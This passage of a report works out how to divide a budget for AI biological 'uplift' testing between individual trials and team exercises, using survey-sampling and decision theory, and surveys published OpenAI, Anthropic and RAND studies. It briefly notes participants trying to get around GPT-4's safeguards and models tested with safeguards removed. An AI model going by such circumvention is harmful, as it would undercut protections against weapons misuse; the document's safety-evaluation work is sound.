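One more unit lowers this variance by about 4*w*²*s*²/*n*². If the unit costs *c*, the reduction per unit of money is 4*w*²*s*²/(*cn*²). At the best split, this quantity is the same for both designs, because otherwise the tester could gain precision by moving money from one to the other. It follows that:

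- the number of units in each design should be proportional to *ws* / √*c*;
- the spending on each design should be proportional to *ws*√*c*.

Suppose the budget is 100, each participant costs 1, each team costs 4, both designs have equal spread, and the risk weights are 0.7 for lone attackers and 0.3 for groups. Spending on individual trials and team exercises should then be in the ratio 0.7 × √1 to 0.3 × √4, or 0.7 to 0.6. Teams therefore get 0.6/1.3, or 46%, of the money, although groups have only 30% of the risk weight. The budget buys about 54 participants and 11 or 12 teams. A split of 52 participants and 12 teams costs exactly 100, and both numbers divide evenly between the arms.

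Spending 46% of the money on teams minimizes the variance, but any share from 31% to 62% keeps the variance within 10% of that minimum and widens the confidence interval by at most 5%. Extreme splits are much worse. For example, spending 10% on teams would make the variance about two and a half times the minimum.

To be added together, both uplifts must also be on the same scale, ideally as changes in the chance of a successful attack. Testing more participants does not help a tester judge what a gain in laboratory success or in a plan's score means for a real attack.

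### How the inputs change the split

Testers can take rough estimates from the Active Site trial and RAND's exercise, but costs and spreads vary a lot between studies. The table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Teams' share of spending | Participants | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54 | 11.5 |
| A team costs 9 instead of 4 | 56% | 44 | 6 |
| Team results vary half as much | 30% | 70 | 7.5 |
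| Team results vary twice as much | 63% | 37 | 16 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 18% | 82 | 4.5 |
| Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 67% | 33 | 17 |

When teams cost more, the tester runs fewer of them but spends a larger share of the budget on them. If the tester kept the teams' share at 46% when the price rose to 9, the money would buy only five teams, and most of the uncertainty about the added risk would come from groups. For this goal, a high price justifies cutting a design's share only when the tester can no longer afford enough units to affect a decision.

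The assumption of equal spread may well be wrong. When the outcome is success or failure, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. It is about 0.25 at a success rate of 7%, close to Active Site's result for all three core tasks, and 0.5 at 50%. If individuals succeeded 7% of the time and teams 50%, the standard deviation for teams would be twice as large, and teams should get 63% of the money. A tester who assumed equal spread and spent 46% on teams would get about 12% more variance than necessary.

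Only the ratios of the costs and spreads matter, which helps when the total cost is hard to predict. *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (Kadane, 2005) describes an audit for which Kadane could guess the relative costs of different kinds of records, but his estimates of the absolute costs might have been wrong by a factor of two or even five. He ordered the sample so that the allocation would be the best possible wherever the money ran out. In the example, a tester could recruit in batches of 28 participants and six teams, at a cost of 52 per batch. If recruitment proved expensive and the work stopped after one batch, the proportions would still be right. The decision to stop must not depend on the results so far, or it could bias them.

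### Where the formula comes from

In survey sampling, researchers divide a population into groups called strata and decide how many people to sample from each. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule makes each sample proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation, assuming that every observation costs the same (Wright 2016, *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*). The version with costs also divides by the square root of the stratum's cost per observation. Statisticians often call both versions Neyman allocation, although Kadane notes that others had anticipated Neyman, one of them as early as 1883. The version with costs is now routine enough that statistical software such as SAS offers it as an option (*The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*).

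For uplift testing, risk weights replace the sizes of the strata, and each stratum provides a difference between two arms instead of an average, but the algebra stays the same. The formula rarely gives whole numbers, and rounding matters more when there are only a few teams. Wright's algorithms avoid rounding by adding one unit at a time to the stratum where it reduces the variance most.

A search found no published use of such a rule to divide uplift testing between individuals and teams, so applying it here is this report's own idea. The closest published work is a model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, which divides testing resources by the severity of the danger. In their simulations, a tester who looks only for dangers just beyond current models increasingly underestimates the danger as models improve, while one who looks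 only for a distant threshold cannot see models approaching it. They recommend balancing the two kinds of testing, but do not consider types of attacker or the choice between individuals and teams.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends part of this calculation, modeling uplift explicitly for different attackers and reporting it separately for each. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues divided their participants roughly equally among four weapon types and three experimental groups. Equal numbers are a reasonable default when a tester knows little about the weights, but they give the most precise result only if *ws*/√*c* is the same everywhere.

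### When to run only one design

The example so far leaves out fixed costs, which METR reports made up most of the cost of the Active Site trial. If each design costs 40 to set up, running both leaves 20 of the original 100 for participants, while running one leaves 60. With both, the formula still gives the same proportions, but the 20 buys only about 11 participants and two teams, and the variance is five times as large as it would be without fixed costs.

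Testers cannot use the survey formula to decide whether to drop a design. Survey researchers need at least one observation from every stratum, and as Kadane points out, the variance is infinite without it. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026), a paper on database queries, adds a fixed cost per stratum, but only after the strata have been chosen. But a tester who skips team exercises still has some idea of how much AI helps groups and can use that judgment in place of data.

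To compare the options, the tester has to state how uncertain that judgment is. Suppose results have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as they do when about 20% succeed, and the tester's uncertainty about each uplift before any study has a standard deviation of 20 points. The prior judgment is then equivalent to 16 units of data for each attacker type, calculated as (2 × 40 / 20)². The table shows how much uncertainty about the added risk would remain under each option.

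| Use of a budget of 100, with fixed costs of 40 per design | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| No study | 15.2 points |
| Both designs: 12 participants and 2 teams | 12.0 points |
| Individual trial only: 60 participants | 8.8 points |
| Team exercise only: 15 teams | 14.6 points |

The individual trial alone is clearly best. If the risk weights were reversed, giving groups 0.7, the team exercise alone would be best, leaving 11.7 points of uncertainty compared with 14.3 for the individual trial alone.

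Larger budgets favor running both designs, because each additional participant in a design reduces the uncertainty by less than the one before. With the original weights, running both becomes better than running only the individual trial at a budget of about 200. METR suggests that AI companies could pool funds for trials. Two companies with 100 each could reach that budget together and pay the fixed costs only once.

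Sharing the setup between designs would also help. If the team exercise could use the individual trial's tasks, staff and assessors at no extra fixed cost, adding teams would become worthwhile at a budget of about 100. Some sharing seems realistic if both designs use the same laboratory task, but much less so if one is a laboratory trial for novices and the other a planning exercise for experts.

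Prior judgment can change the split even without fixed costs. With the same 20 points of prior uncertainty, the best split of a budget of 100 would be about 81 participants and five teams, so teams would get 19% of the money instead of 46%. Their share falls because the prior judgment replaces 16 units of each kind, and 16 teams would have cost 64 while 16 participants would have cost only 16. With 40 points of prior uncertainty, teams would get 39%. The 46% share therefore suits a tester who wants to rely on the data alone, or whose budget is large enough for the data to outweigh any prior judgment.

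### Why precision is not the final aim

A precise estimate of the added risk can still be of little use to a developer, because cases that may call for different safeguards can produce the same total. With weights of 0.7 for lone attackers and 0.3 for groups, an uplift of 10 points for lone attackers and none for groups adds 7 points of risk. So does an uplift of about 23 points for groups and none for lone attackers.

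An estimate can also be precise without changing what anyone does. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes research meant to estimate a quantity from research meant to help choose between actions. In the first case, the benefit of a study is the reduction in variance, which the allocation formula maximizes. When the research informs a choice, the benefit is a lower chance of choosing wrongly, weighted by how much harm the mistake would do. The study's net value is this benefit minus the cost of the study.

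Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's uplift is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards (a miss) causes a loss of 100. Adding unnecessary safeguards causes a loss of 10, for example through lower sales and refused requests from legitimate scientists. Without a study, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 if the developer leaves the safeguards off and 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it adds them, so it should add them.

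Now suppose a study has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the developer adds safeguards only if the result is significant. The expected cost is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 4 + 0.4 = 4.4

The study saves 8 − 4.4 = 3.6, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. No study could be worth more than 8, because that is what the developer would save by knowing the truth.

With 36% power, about what Active Site had for detecting a doubling of the odds of success, the expected loss from following the study's result would be 12.8 + 0.4 = 13.2. That is worse than adding safeguards without a study. Even after a null result, the chance that the uplift is dangerous would be 14%, and safeguards are worth adding whenever that chance is above about 9%. The developer would add them whatever the study found, so the study would not reduce the expected loss.

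In this example, a study needs about 62% power to have any value, so splitting the budget for one good study between two can waste all of it. If an individual trial has 80% power and the tester moves half of its participants to a second trial that costs the same per person, each trial will have only about 55% power, which is too low to change a decision.

The required power depends heavily on the costs. If a miss cost 1,000 instead of 100, a study would need about 96% power to justify leaving the safeguards off, close to the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. But a weak study can be valuable if the developer would otherwise leave the safeguards off. With a 5% chance of danger and the original costs, leaving them off is the better choice without a study, at an expected cost of 5. A study with 36% power would reduce the expected cost to about 3.7, because a positive result would persuade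 the developer to add the safeguards. A small team exercise may be more useful to a developer with no plans for safeguards against groups than to one that already intends to add them.

### The decision rule matters as much as the split

The study with 36% power has no value partly because the developer acts only on results that are significant at the 5% level. That standard makes false alarms rare but causes many more misses, and a miss is ten times as harmful. If the developer instead added safeguards whenever the AI arm did better than the control arm by any amount, the same study would catch about 90% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for half of the safe ones. The expected loss would be about 6, which is 2 lower, with no additional participants.

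Decision rules can be stricter than the 5% standard. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved significantly both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones, after correcting for multiple comparisons. The improvement also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range in both tasks. These conditions reduce false alarms, but each makes it more likely that a test will miss real uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and they want researchers to report uncorrected results too.

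Changing the rule can even change which design is better. Suppose the developer decides separately on safeguards against lone attackers and safeguards against groups, and each decision has the same probabilities and costs as above. A dangerous uplift is 30 points, a safe one is zero, results have a standard deviation of 40 points, and there are no fixed costs. The table shows how much each use of the budget would save across the two decisions.

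| Use of a budget of 100 | Safeguards only after a significant result | Safeguards whenever danger is more than 9% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 participants | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 52 participants and 12 teams | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 25 teams | 0 | 3.8 |

Under the significance rule, the tester should spend the whole budget on individual trials. A team exercise would have only 36% power with 12 teams and 59% with 25, so neither size could change a decision. Under the rule that weighs the costs, 12 teams provide some useful evidence, and splitting the budget is slightly better. But if the costs at stake for groups were less than about two thirds of those for lone attackers, testing 100 individuals would again be better.

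The same method can determine how large a study should be once a developer has stated the probabilities and losses. In the example, if a miss counts as a loss of 100 and each participant as a loss of 0.02, an individual trial judged by the significance rule would have its highest net value at about 95 participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that there is no objective way to find an optimal size for an uplift study. They are right that sample-size formulas alone cannot provide one, since the answer depends on someone's judgment of the stakes.

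## Dividing the budget when the attacker mix is uncertain

The basic formula assumes the risk weights are known. In the running example, lone attackers have 0.7 of the risk weight and groups 0.3, a participant costs 1 and a team costs 4, and the formula gives teams 46% of a budget of 100. In practice, a tester would be unsure of the weights because the incident records support very different shares. Accounting for that uncertainty can leave the teams' share at 46%, raise it slightly to 51%, or raise it to 80% if the tester wants protection against every possible mix of attackers.

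### Three rules for an uncertain mix

Consider a tester who has to estimate the added risk before learning anything more about the mix, and who wants the smallest expected squared error. Part of the error comes from mismeasuring the two uplifts, and larger studies reduce it. The rest comes from using the wrong weights, and it stays the same however the tester divides the money. If *V* is the variance of each estimated uplift and *w* is now the expected weight:

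expected squared error = *w*<sub>L</sub>²*V*<sub>L</sub> + *w*<sub>G</sub>²*V*<sub>G</sub> + a constant

Only the expected weights affect the split, so teams still get 46% whether the tester is sure that groups have 30% of the risk weight or thinks the figure could be anything from 0% to 60%. This assumes that the mix and the uplifts are unrelated.

A committee of the US National Research Council made a similar point in 2008, when it reviewed a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS had asked experts for a distribution of probabilities for each event, and the committee showed that using only the average of each distribution would have given the same results.

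A tester should average the risk weights across the possible attacker mixes before scaling them to sum to one. Suppose lone attackers are equally likely to make 53% or 92% of attempts, and a successful group attack does five times the harm. Groups then make 27.5% of attempts on average, so their scaled weight is (5 × 0.275) / (5 × 0.275 + 0.725), or 65%. Scaling each case first gives 82% and 30%, which average 56%. That figure is too low because it counts both cases equally, even though the case with more group attacks has more total harm.

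The split changes if the tester will learn the mix after the studies but before the decision, for example from an intelligence agency. It also changes if several governments, each facing a different mix, will use the same results. In both cases the final estimate will use the actual weights, so the average error depends on the average squared weight. The formula should therefore use the root mean square of each weight, which is the square root of the sum of its variance and the square of its mean. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.74 and 0.39, and teams get 51% of the money.

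This change is small, and a tester who kept the 46% split would get only about 1% more variance on average. Even if all the risk came from a single attacker type, with a 70% chance that the type was lone attackers, teams would get only 57% of the budget.

The third rule is to prepare for the worst mix. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recommend this approach when a defender can't assign reliable probabilities to an attacker's choices. The defender lists every set of probabilities that fits the known facts, called the uncertainty set, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. If the uncertainty set includes every mix from all lone attackers to all groups, the variance is highest at one of those extremes. The tester minimizes that highest variance by measuring both uplifts equally precisely. If individual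 and team results have equal spread, that means testing 20 participants and 20 teams, so teams get 80% of the money.

The table shows, in percentage points, the standard error of the estimated added risk under each rule, assuming results have a standard deviation of 40 points.

| Rule | Participants | Teams | Teams' share of spending | Error at weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Error if only lone attackers matter | Error if only groups matter |
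|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected weights | 54 | 11.5 | 46% | 10.4 | 10.9 | 23.6 |
| Root mean square | 49 | 13 | 51% | 10.5 | 11.5 | 22.4 |
| Worst mix | 20 | 20 | 80% | 13.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

The worst-mix rule protects against a wrong estimate of the attacker mix, but it makes the confidence interval 31% wider at the expected mix. It also gives the same split as an expected weight of two thirds for groups, which a tester may have no reason to believe. The split is more moderate when the range of possible weights is narrower. If the tester is confident that groups have between 10% and 50% of the risk weight, the rule gives teams 63% of the money, for a total of about 37 participants and 16 teams. Expected weights seem the better default, with the worst-mix rule as a check on how badly the chosen split would perform if the weights were wrong.

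The spread of results is also uncertain, especially when it is estimated from a small pilot. *Bayesian optimal sample design for surveys with heteroscedasticity* (Mendelson and Elliott, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this uncertainty in surveys. It chooses the sample with the lowest expected variance given everything the pilot leaves uncertain, rather than treating the pilot's estimates as exact. In simulations with 90 artificial populations, the method did as well as the alternatives or better. A tester who estimates the spread between teams from RAND's twelve plans should take at least as much care with the uncertainty in that estimate.

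### Attackers who respond

These rules treat the attacker mix as fixed but unknown. But attackers make choices, and they may know things that the tester doesn't. Brown and Cox criticize probabilistic risk assessment on these grounds. The method multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. Engineers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactors, but attackers, unlike reactors, can change their plans in response to a risk assessment.

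In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the plan with better odds would defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will switch to A. Defending only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both would save 576,000.

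Hedging helps only modestly here, and only if the attacker can do the research. An attacker who couldn't would always choose B, so partial protection against both plans would save 60,000 fewer lives than full protection against B.

Past success rates can mislead for a related reason. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, plan B works better than plan A for both kinds of attacker. Elite attackers succeed 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while ordinary attackers succeed 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. Yet A has the higher overall success rate, 46% against 11%, because elite attackers nearly always used it. Stronger defenses against A would push both kinds of attacker toward B, where they succeed more often. Testers face the same problem when they compare the past success of lone attackers and groups, because the two types often chose different weapons.

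The National Research Council's committee concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It proposed three kinds of model instead, which committee members Parnell, Borio and colleagues summarize in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). One represents the attacker's actions as decisions. Another represents the defender's investments, the attacker's reaction to them and the defender's response to an attack. The third uses game theory with uncertain consequences. In all three, the analyst enters the attackers' goals and options, and the model calculates what the attackers would do.

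For uplift testing, the most important attacker response may be that AI encourages more people to act alone. Righetti's model includes a version of this, with attempts doubling among people without PhDs. Suppose AI raises a lone attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6%. If the number of attempts stays at 100, AI adds four successes. If attempts double to 200, it adds ten. Six of those ten come from the extra attempts, which no uplift study measures.

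In the running example, a doubling of lone attempts would lower the teams' share of spending from 46% to 35%. Any error in their measured success rate with AI would then affect twice as many lone attempts, so measuring that rate precisely would matter more. But if a developer's safeguards stop novices working alone, some may look for a partner with more expertise, which would make groups more important.

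*Rare Events* (2009), by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, uses a simple game to show why good defenses make attacks harder to predict. The defender protects the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the second, then protects both until they match the third, and so on. When the money runs out, several targets are equally attractive, so the attacker has no reason to choose one of them over another. This result holds if both sides place the same value on each target; otherwise, attacks remain somewhat predictable.

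A developer that keeps strengthening its safeguards against whichever attacker type is more dangerous should expect something similar. The old attacker mix would become a worse guide as the safeguards improved. But the comparison is loose, because an attacker can switch targets far more easily than a lone attacker can form a competent group.

JASON also warns that nobody can validate a model that predicts attacks of a kind that has never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Brown and Cox (2011), replying to defenders of probabilistic risk assessment, add that expert estimates of attack probabilities may be worse than useless when attackers know things the analysts don't. These are strong reasons to distrust a precise attacker mix, but weaker reasons to avoid weights altogether, because the tester still has to divide the budget, and even using an uncertainty set means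 judging which mixes are possible.

### Varying the scenarios instead of forecasting

RAND handled the same problem by using a range of scenarios to reduce the chance of being "too wrong", without trying to find the right one. Mouton and colleagues argue that attack planning has "structural indeterminacy", meaning that nobody has yet defined all the parts of the problem or how they relate. Real attacks have often differed from predicted ones, so a test built around a few likely threats could lead to safeguards that work against those threats and fail against others.

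This is a good argument for variety, especially when the aim is to discover unexpected dangers. But averaging the results gives each scenario a weight. RAND assigned three of its twelve main teams to each scenario, so each counted for 25% of the average. All four scenarios described organizations, so lone attackers had no weight. If RAND had also included its three extra teams in a simple average, the scenario they worked on would have counted for 40%. These weights affect the average just as forecasts would, although RAND did not intend them as forecasts.

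A tester can keep the variety by publishing separate results for each scenario and stating the weights behind any average. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own. However, the average will be less precise. If one scenario has a weight of 55% and three others have 15% each, assigning equal numbers of teams gives about 48% more variance than assigning teams in proportion to the weights. That loss of precision may be worth accepting to find a danger that nobody expected. Assigning most teams according to the weights and reserving a few for unlikely scenarios is a compromise that loses less precision.

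JASON suggests having several independent red teams rank possible targets and treating the differences between their lists as a sign of how uncertain the predictions are. It does not specify how many teams this would take or how large each should be.

### What one design can reveal about the other

An individual trial also provides some evidence about groups. If a model helps people working alone more than expected, it probably helps groups more than expected too. If the two uplifts have a correlation of ρ in the tester's beliefs, learning one exactly removes a share ρ² of the variance in the other, or 64% for a correlation of 0.8.

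Correlation between the uplifts can make team exercises unnecessary. With 20 points of prior uncertainty about each uplift and no fixed costs, the best split is 81 participants and five teams if the uplifts are unrelated, but 100 participants and no teams if their correlation is 0.8. Testing those 100 participants would remove about 55% of the variance in the groups' uplift. Removing as much directly would take about 20 teams, which would cost almost as much as 80 participants.

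The benefit falls quickly at lower correlations. At 0.5, the best split includes about three teams. Even an unlimited number of participants in individual trials would provide only as much information about groups as about 28 teams at a correlation of 0.8, or about three teams at 0.4.

We can't estimate this correlation from published uplift studies, because that would require testing several models or tasks with both individuals and teams. There is reason to expect it to be well below one. If AI mainly replaces a teammate's advice, it could help lone attackers a great deal and groups very little. If AI mainly solves advanced problems, it could help groups of experts but not novices, who would fail at an earlier step.

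*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for testers who don't trust a correlation. The method chooses where to try out a policy that will later apply in other places. It assumes only a limit on how much the policy's effect can differ between any two places, and it minimizes worst-case regret, the largest possible loss from making the wrong decision. If effects may differ a lot, each decision should rely only on evidence from the nearest tested place. Including more distant places would reduce random error but could add enough bias to outweigh that reduction.

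In uplift testing, the "nearest" attacker type is the one whose uplift can differ least, which may not be the one with the same number of people. Suppose a tester can study two of four attacker types: lone novices, lone experts, groups of novices and groups of experts. If uplift can differ by up to 10 points between individuals and groups of equal skill, but by up to 20 points between novices and experts, the tester should study one novice type and one expert type. Both studies could be individual trials, which are cheaper. If teamwork matters more than skill, the tester should study one individual type and one group type.

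The most useful study is the one that best informs decisions about all the attacker types, including those it doesn't test. Testing whichever type AI is expected to help most may not achieve this. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) examined a similar rule for a mobile money program in South Asia and found that policies based on experiments at the sites with the largest expected effects were much less efficient than policies based on the best-chosen sites. Random selection also did badly.

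Cheap measurements can also reduce the number of teams needed. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) considers studies with a surrogate outcome, an easily obtained result that predicts the one of interest, and allocates the expensive measurements according to how much the prediction errors vary. For example, if tests of members' individual skills predicted 64% of the variance in team scores, the remaining standard deviation would be 60% of the original. Under the basic formula, the teams' share of spending would then fall from 46% to 34%.

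### Individual trials first, team exercises if needed

A tester who doesn't know the correlation can run an individual trial first and state in advance which results would trigger a team exercise. *From Local to Global* (2019) examines the same choice in policy experiments, where a decision-maker must decide when to run a new experiment in the place of interest instead of extrapolating from existing evidence. It found that data on people's characteristics before the experiment were crucial. A tester should therefore record participants' education, laboratory experience and AI skills to help show how closely they resemble members of a particular group.

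Suppose the tester expects an uplift of 10 points for each attacker type, with a prior uncertainty of 20 points for each and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. The developer considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so it will add safeguards against groups if their uplift is more likely than not to exceed 15 points. The tester starts with 60 participants. The table shows what different results would imply for groups.

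| Uplift measured in the individual trial | Expected uplift for groups | Chance that groups' uplift exceeds 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | −3 points | 11% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 36% |
| 40 points | 29 points | 84% |

The tester could sensibly run a team exercise when the chance is between 20% and 80%, which corresponds to a measured uplift between about −1 and 37 points. Results outside that range would be clear enough to decide without one. The tester would have about a 57% chance of needing the exercise. If a miss were worse than a false alarm, the range should start lower, so that some lower measured uplifts would also lead to a team exercise.

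The team exercise has to be large to reduce the uncertainty about groups by much. After the individual trial, that uncertainty would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The remaining 40 of the budget would buy ten teams, which would reduce it only to about 12. Thirty teams would reduce it to about 10 but would cost 120. The trigger should therefore release new money, perhaps from a fund shared by several companies, rather than the money left over from the first study.

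A null result from novices may not rule out a large uplift for skilled groups, because modest help from AI could raise a skilled group's chance of success by many more points than a novice's. The correlation between the two uplifts may therefore be low. A tester worried about skilled groups would learn more from an individual trial with experts. If that is too expensive, the rule could require a team exercise whenever the novice trial's confidence interval includes a worrying effect.

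Running the studies one after the other also takes longer than running them together. If each took as long as the Active Site trial, the team exercise would probably test a newer model than the individual trial did. The tester can shorten the gap by writing the scenarios, finding judges and getting ethics approval for the team exercise while the first study is running.

The tester can also adjust the split as data arrive. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that allocation becomes a series of decisions when researchers learn the spreads from the same samples they use for the estimate. After each batch, the tester would re-estimate the spreads and recalculate the split.

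### Testing individuals and teams in one study

The alternative is to randomize both teamwork and AI access in a single study, as *The Cybernetic Teammate* did for product development. Participants come from the same pool and attempt the same task, those with AI access use the same model, and the same judges score everyone's work. Differences in skill, task or model therefore can't explain a difference between individual and team uplift. The individual and team tests also share their fixed costs.

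A combined study with 52 people working alone and 12 teams would cost 100 in the running example, not counting setup. It would estimate each uplift about as precisely as two separate studies of those sizes, but it would be far too small to show whether the uplifts differ. If results have a standard deviation of 40 points, the minimum detectable difference between the uplifts would be about 72 points. Detecting a difference of 20 points would take a budget of about 1,130, even with the best split. The main reasons to combine the designs are therefore shared costs and a fair comparison, because a single affordable study is unlikely to show whether AI helps individuals or teams more.

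Random assignment to teams also has a drawback, because real attackers choose their partners, may have known them for years, and can look for the skills they lack. Teams of strangers may therefore gain less from working together than a real group would, which may make AI seem more valuable to them. JASON argues that a red team should resemble the group it imitates in skills, training and contacts. A tester could recruit sets of three people who already work together, then randomly decide which sets work as teams and which split up to work alone. This would keep the comparison random and make the teams more realistic, although three people with the same training would still lack the mix of specialists that makes some groups dangerous.

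## How developers and government testers have divided their studies

Most people who have taken part in published uplift studies worked alone. OpenAI tested only individuals in 2024 but said it planned to study groups later. Anthropic also tested individuals until June 2026, when it put most of its participants into teams. All of those teams had AI, so the exercises show what a team can do with a model but not how much the model helped. Both companies also do much of their biology testing on the model alone, which competes with both kinds of human study for money and staff.

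### The human studies so far

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the company's study of 100 people. Anthropic publishes its trials in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes one trial. In 2026, Anthropic reported two more trials with Claude Mythos Preview, then three human exercises with Claude Mythos 5, and later another with Claude Mythos 5.1. The table lists these and the main studies by other organizations.

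| Study | Unit | Participants | Time per person | Task | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Alone | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Up to 5 hours | Written answers to five research tasks | Averages |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Teams of three | 15 teams of researchers, 4 of them without AI | Up to 80 hours | Written attack plans | Scores by team |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Opus 4, Sonnet 4) | Alone (implied) | Novices, 8 to 10 per arm | Up to 2 days | Written attack plans | Averages |
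| Anthropic, earlier trial (Opus 4.5) | Alone | 10 with AI, 11 without | 16 hours | Written laboratory protocols | Averages |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Alone | 10 novices | A three-day procedure | Laboratory work | Success counts |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Alone | 153 novices | Up to 156 hours | Laboratory work | Success rates |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Alone | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy |
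| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Alone | 527 people | 10 hours in one group | Written attack plans | Effects by weapon type |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Alone | Biologists with doctorates: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 without AI | 16 hours | Written laboratory protocols | Averages |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Alone | 10 biologists with doctorates, all with AI | Up to 16 hours | Written attack scenarios | Summary only |
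| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos 5) | Teams of three | 5 mixed teams, all with AI | Not given | Written attack scenarios | Summary only |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos 5) | Alone | Chemists with doctorates: 7 with AI, 3 without | Not given | Written chemical attack plans | Summary only |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos 5) | Pairs | 6 pairs, all with AI | 16 hours | Plans to protect a crop from disease | Ranking and summary |
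| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos 5.1) | Pairs | 5 pairs, all with AI | 16 hours | Plans to protect a crop from disease | Summary only |

About 940 of these people worked alone, more than half of them in Amazon's study (Gupta and colleagues). Another 82 worked in 31 teams. Only four of these teams, all RAND's, had no AI. Meta has also tested pairs, so the real number of teams is somewhat higher.

Two of the studies are easy to mistake for team exercises. The "groups of 8–10 participants" that Anthropic says drafted plans in its 2025 trial were almost certainly the arms of an individual trial, because Anthropic reports averages for participants. Amazon's "red teams" had one member each. A reader who relied on the wording alone would count hundreds of extra teams. Developers could prevent this by stating how many people produced each scored result.

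Few developers run human trials of any kind. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The comparison evidently leaves out some older work, since OpenAI had published its study of 100 people in 2024.

### Why OpenAI tested individuals

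OpenAI lists "Individuals rather than groups" among the limitations of its 2024 study. It chose individuals because they have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify, but it acknowledges that groups carried out some past attacks too. In Righetti's counts, individuals made 37% of the recorded biological attempts, which supports testing individuals but not testing them exclusively.

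The study's other constraints would have made teams difficult anyway. OpenAI wanted as few people as possible to learn dangerous information. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, checked their criminal records and had them sign confidentiality agreements. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones. OpenAI attributes most of the study's cost to security, the number of participants and the time each one needed. With teams of three, it would have had to screen three times as many people for the same number of results.

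Using teams would have weakened another precaution. Each of OpenAI's five tasks involved a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. A study that asks teams to write a complete plan, as RAND's did, loses that protection. A developer could instead give teams a harmless project that requires the same kind of coordination. OpenAI doesn't give any of this as a reason for testing individuals, but it would matter to any company considering a team exercise.

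OpenAI's study tested 100 people individually. OpenAI says that information hazards, cost and time prevented a larger sample and that the study could detect only very large effects. Each comparison had 25 people per arm, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.8 standard deviations, before any correction for testing several outcomes. Grouping the same 100 people into teams of three would have given about eight teams per arm and raised the minimum detectable effect to about 1.5 standard deviations.

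OpenAI's results also don't isolate the effect of skill. The biologists gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but they used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. The biologists' larger gain could therefore come from their skill or from the less restricted model. It might also be due to chance, because neither group's gain was statistically significant after correction.

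OpenAI suggested that its results may have looked different from RAND's partly because it tested individuals for a few hours, while RAND tested teams for weeks. The two studies also used different models, tasks and scoring.

### Anthropic's 2025 trial

Anthropic used a 2025 trial to help make a release decision. Novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also used a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Every participant made at least one error that would have caused the plan to fail.

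Anthropic judged these results as ratios. By its analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 times and Opus 4's was 2.53 times. Anthropic considered Opus 4's result too close to the lower limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and released the model with its ASL-3 protections. It released Sonnet 4 without them.

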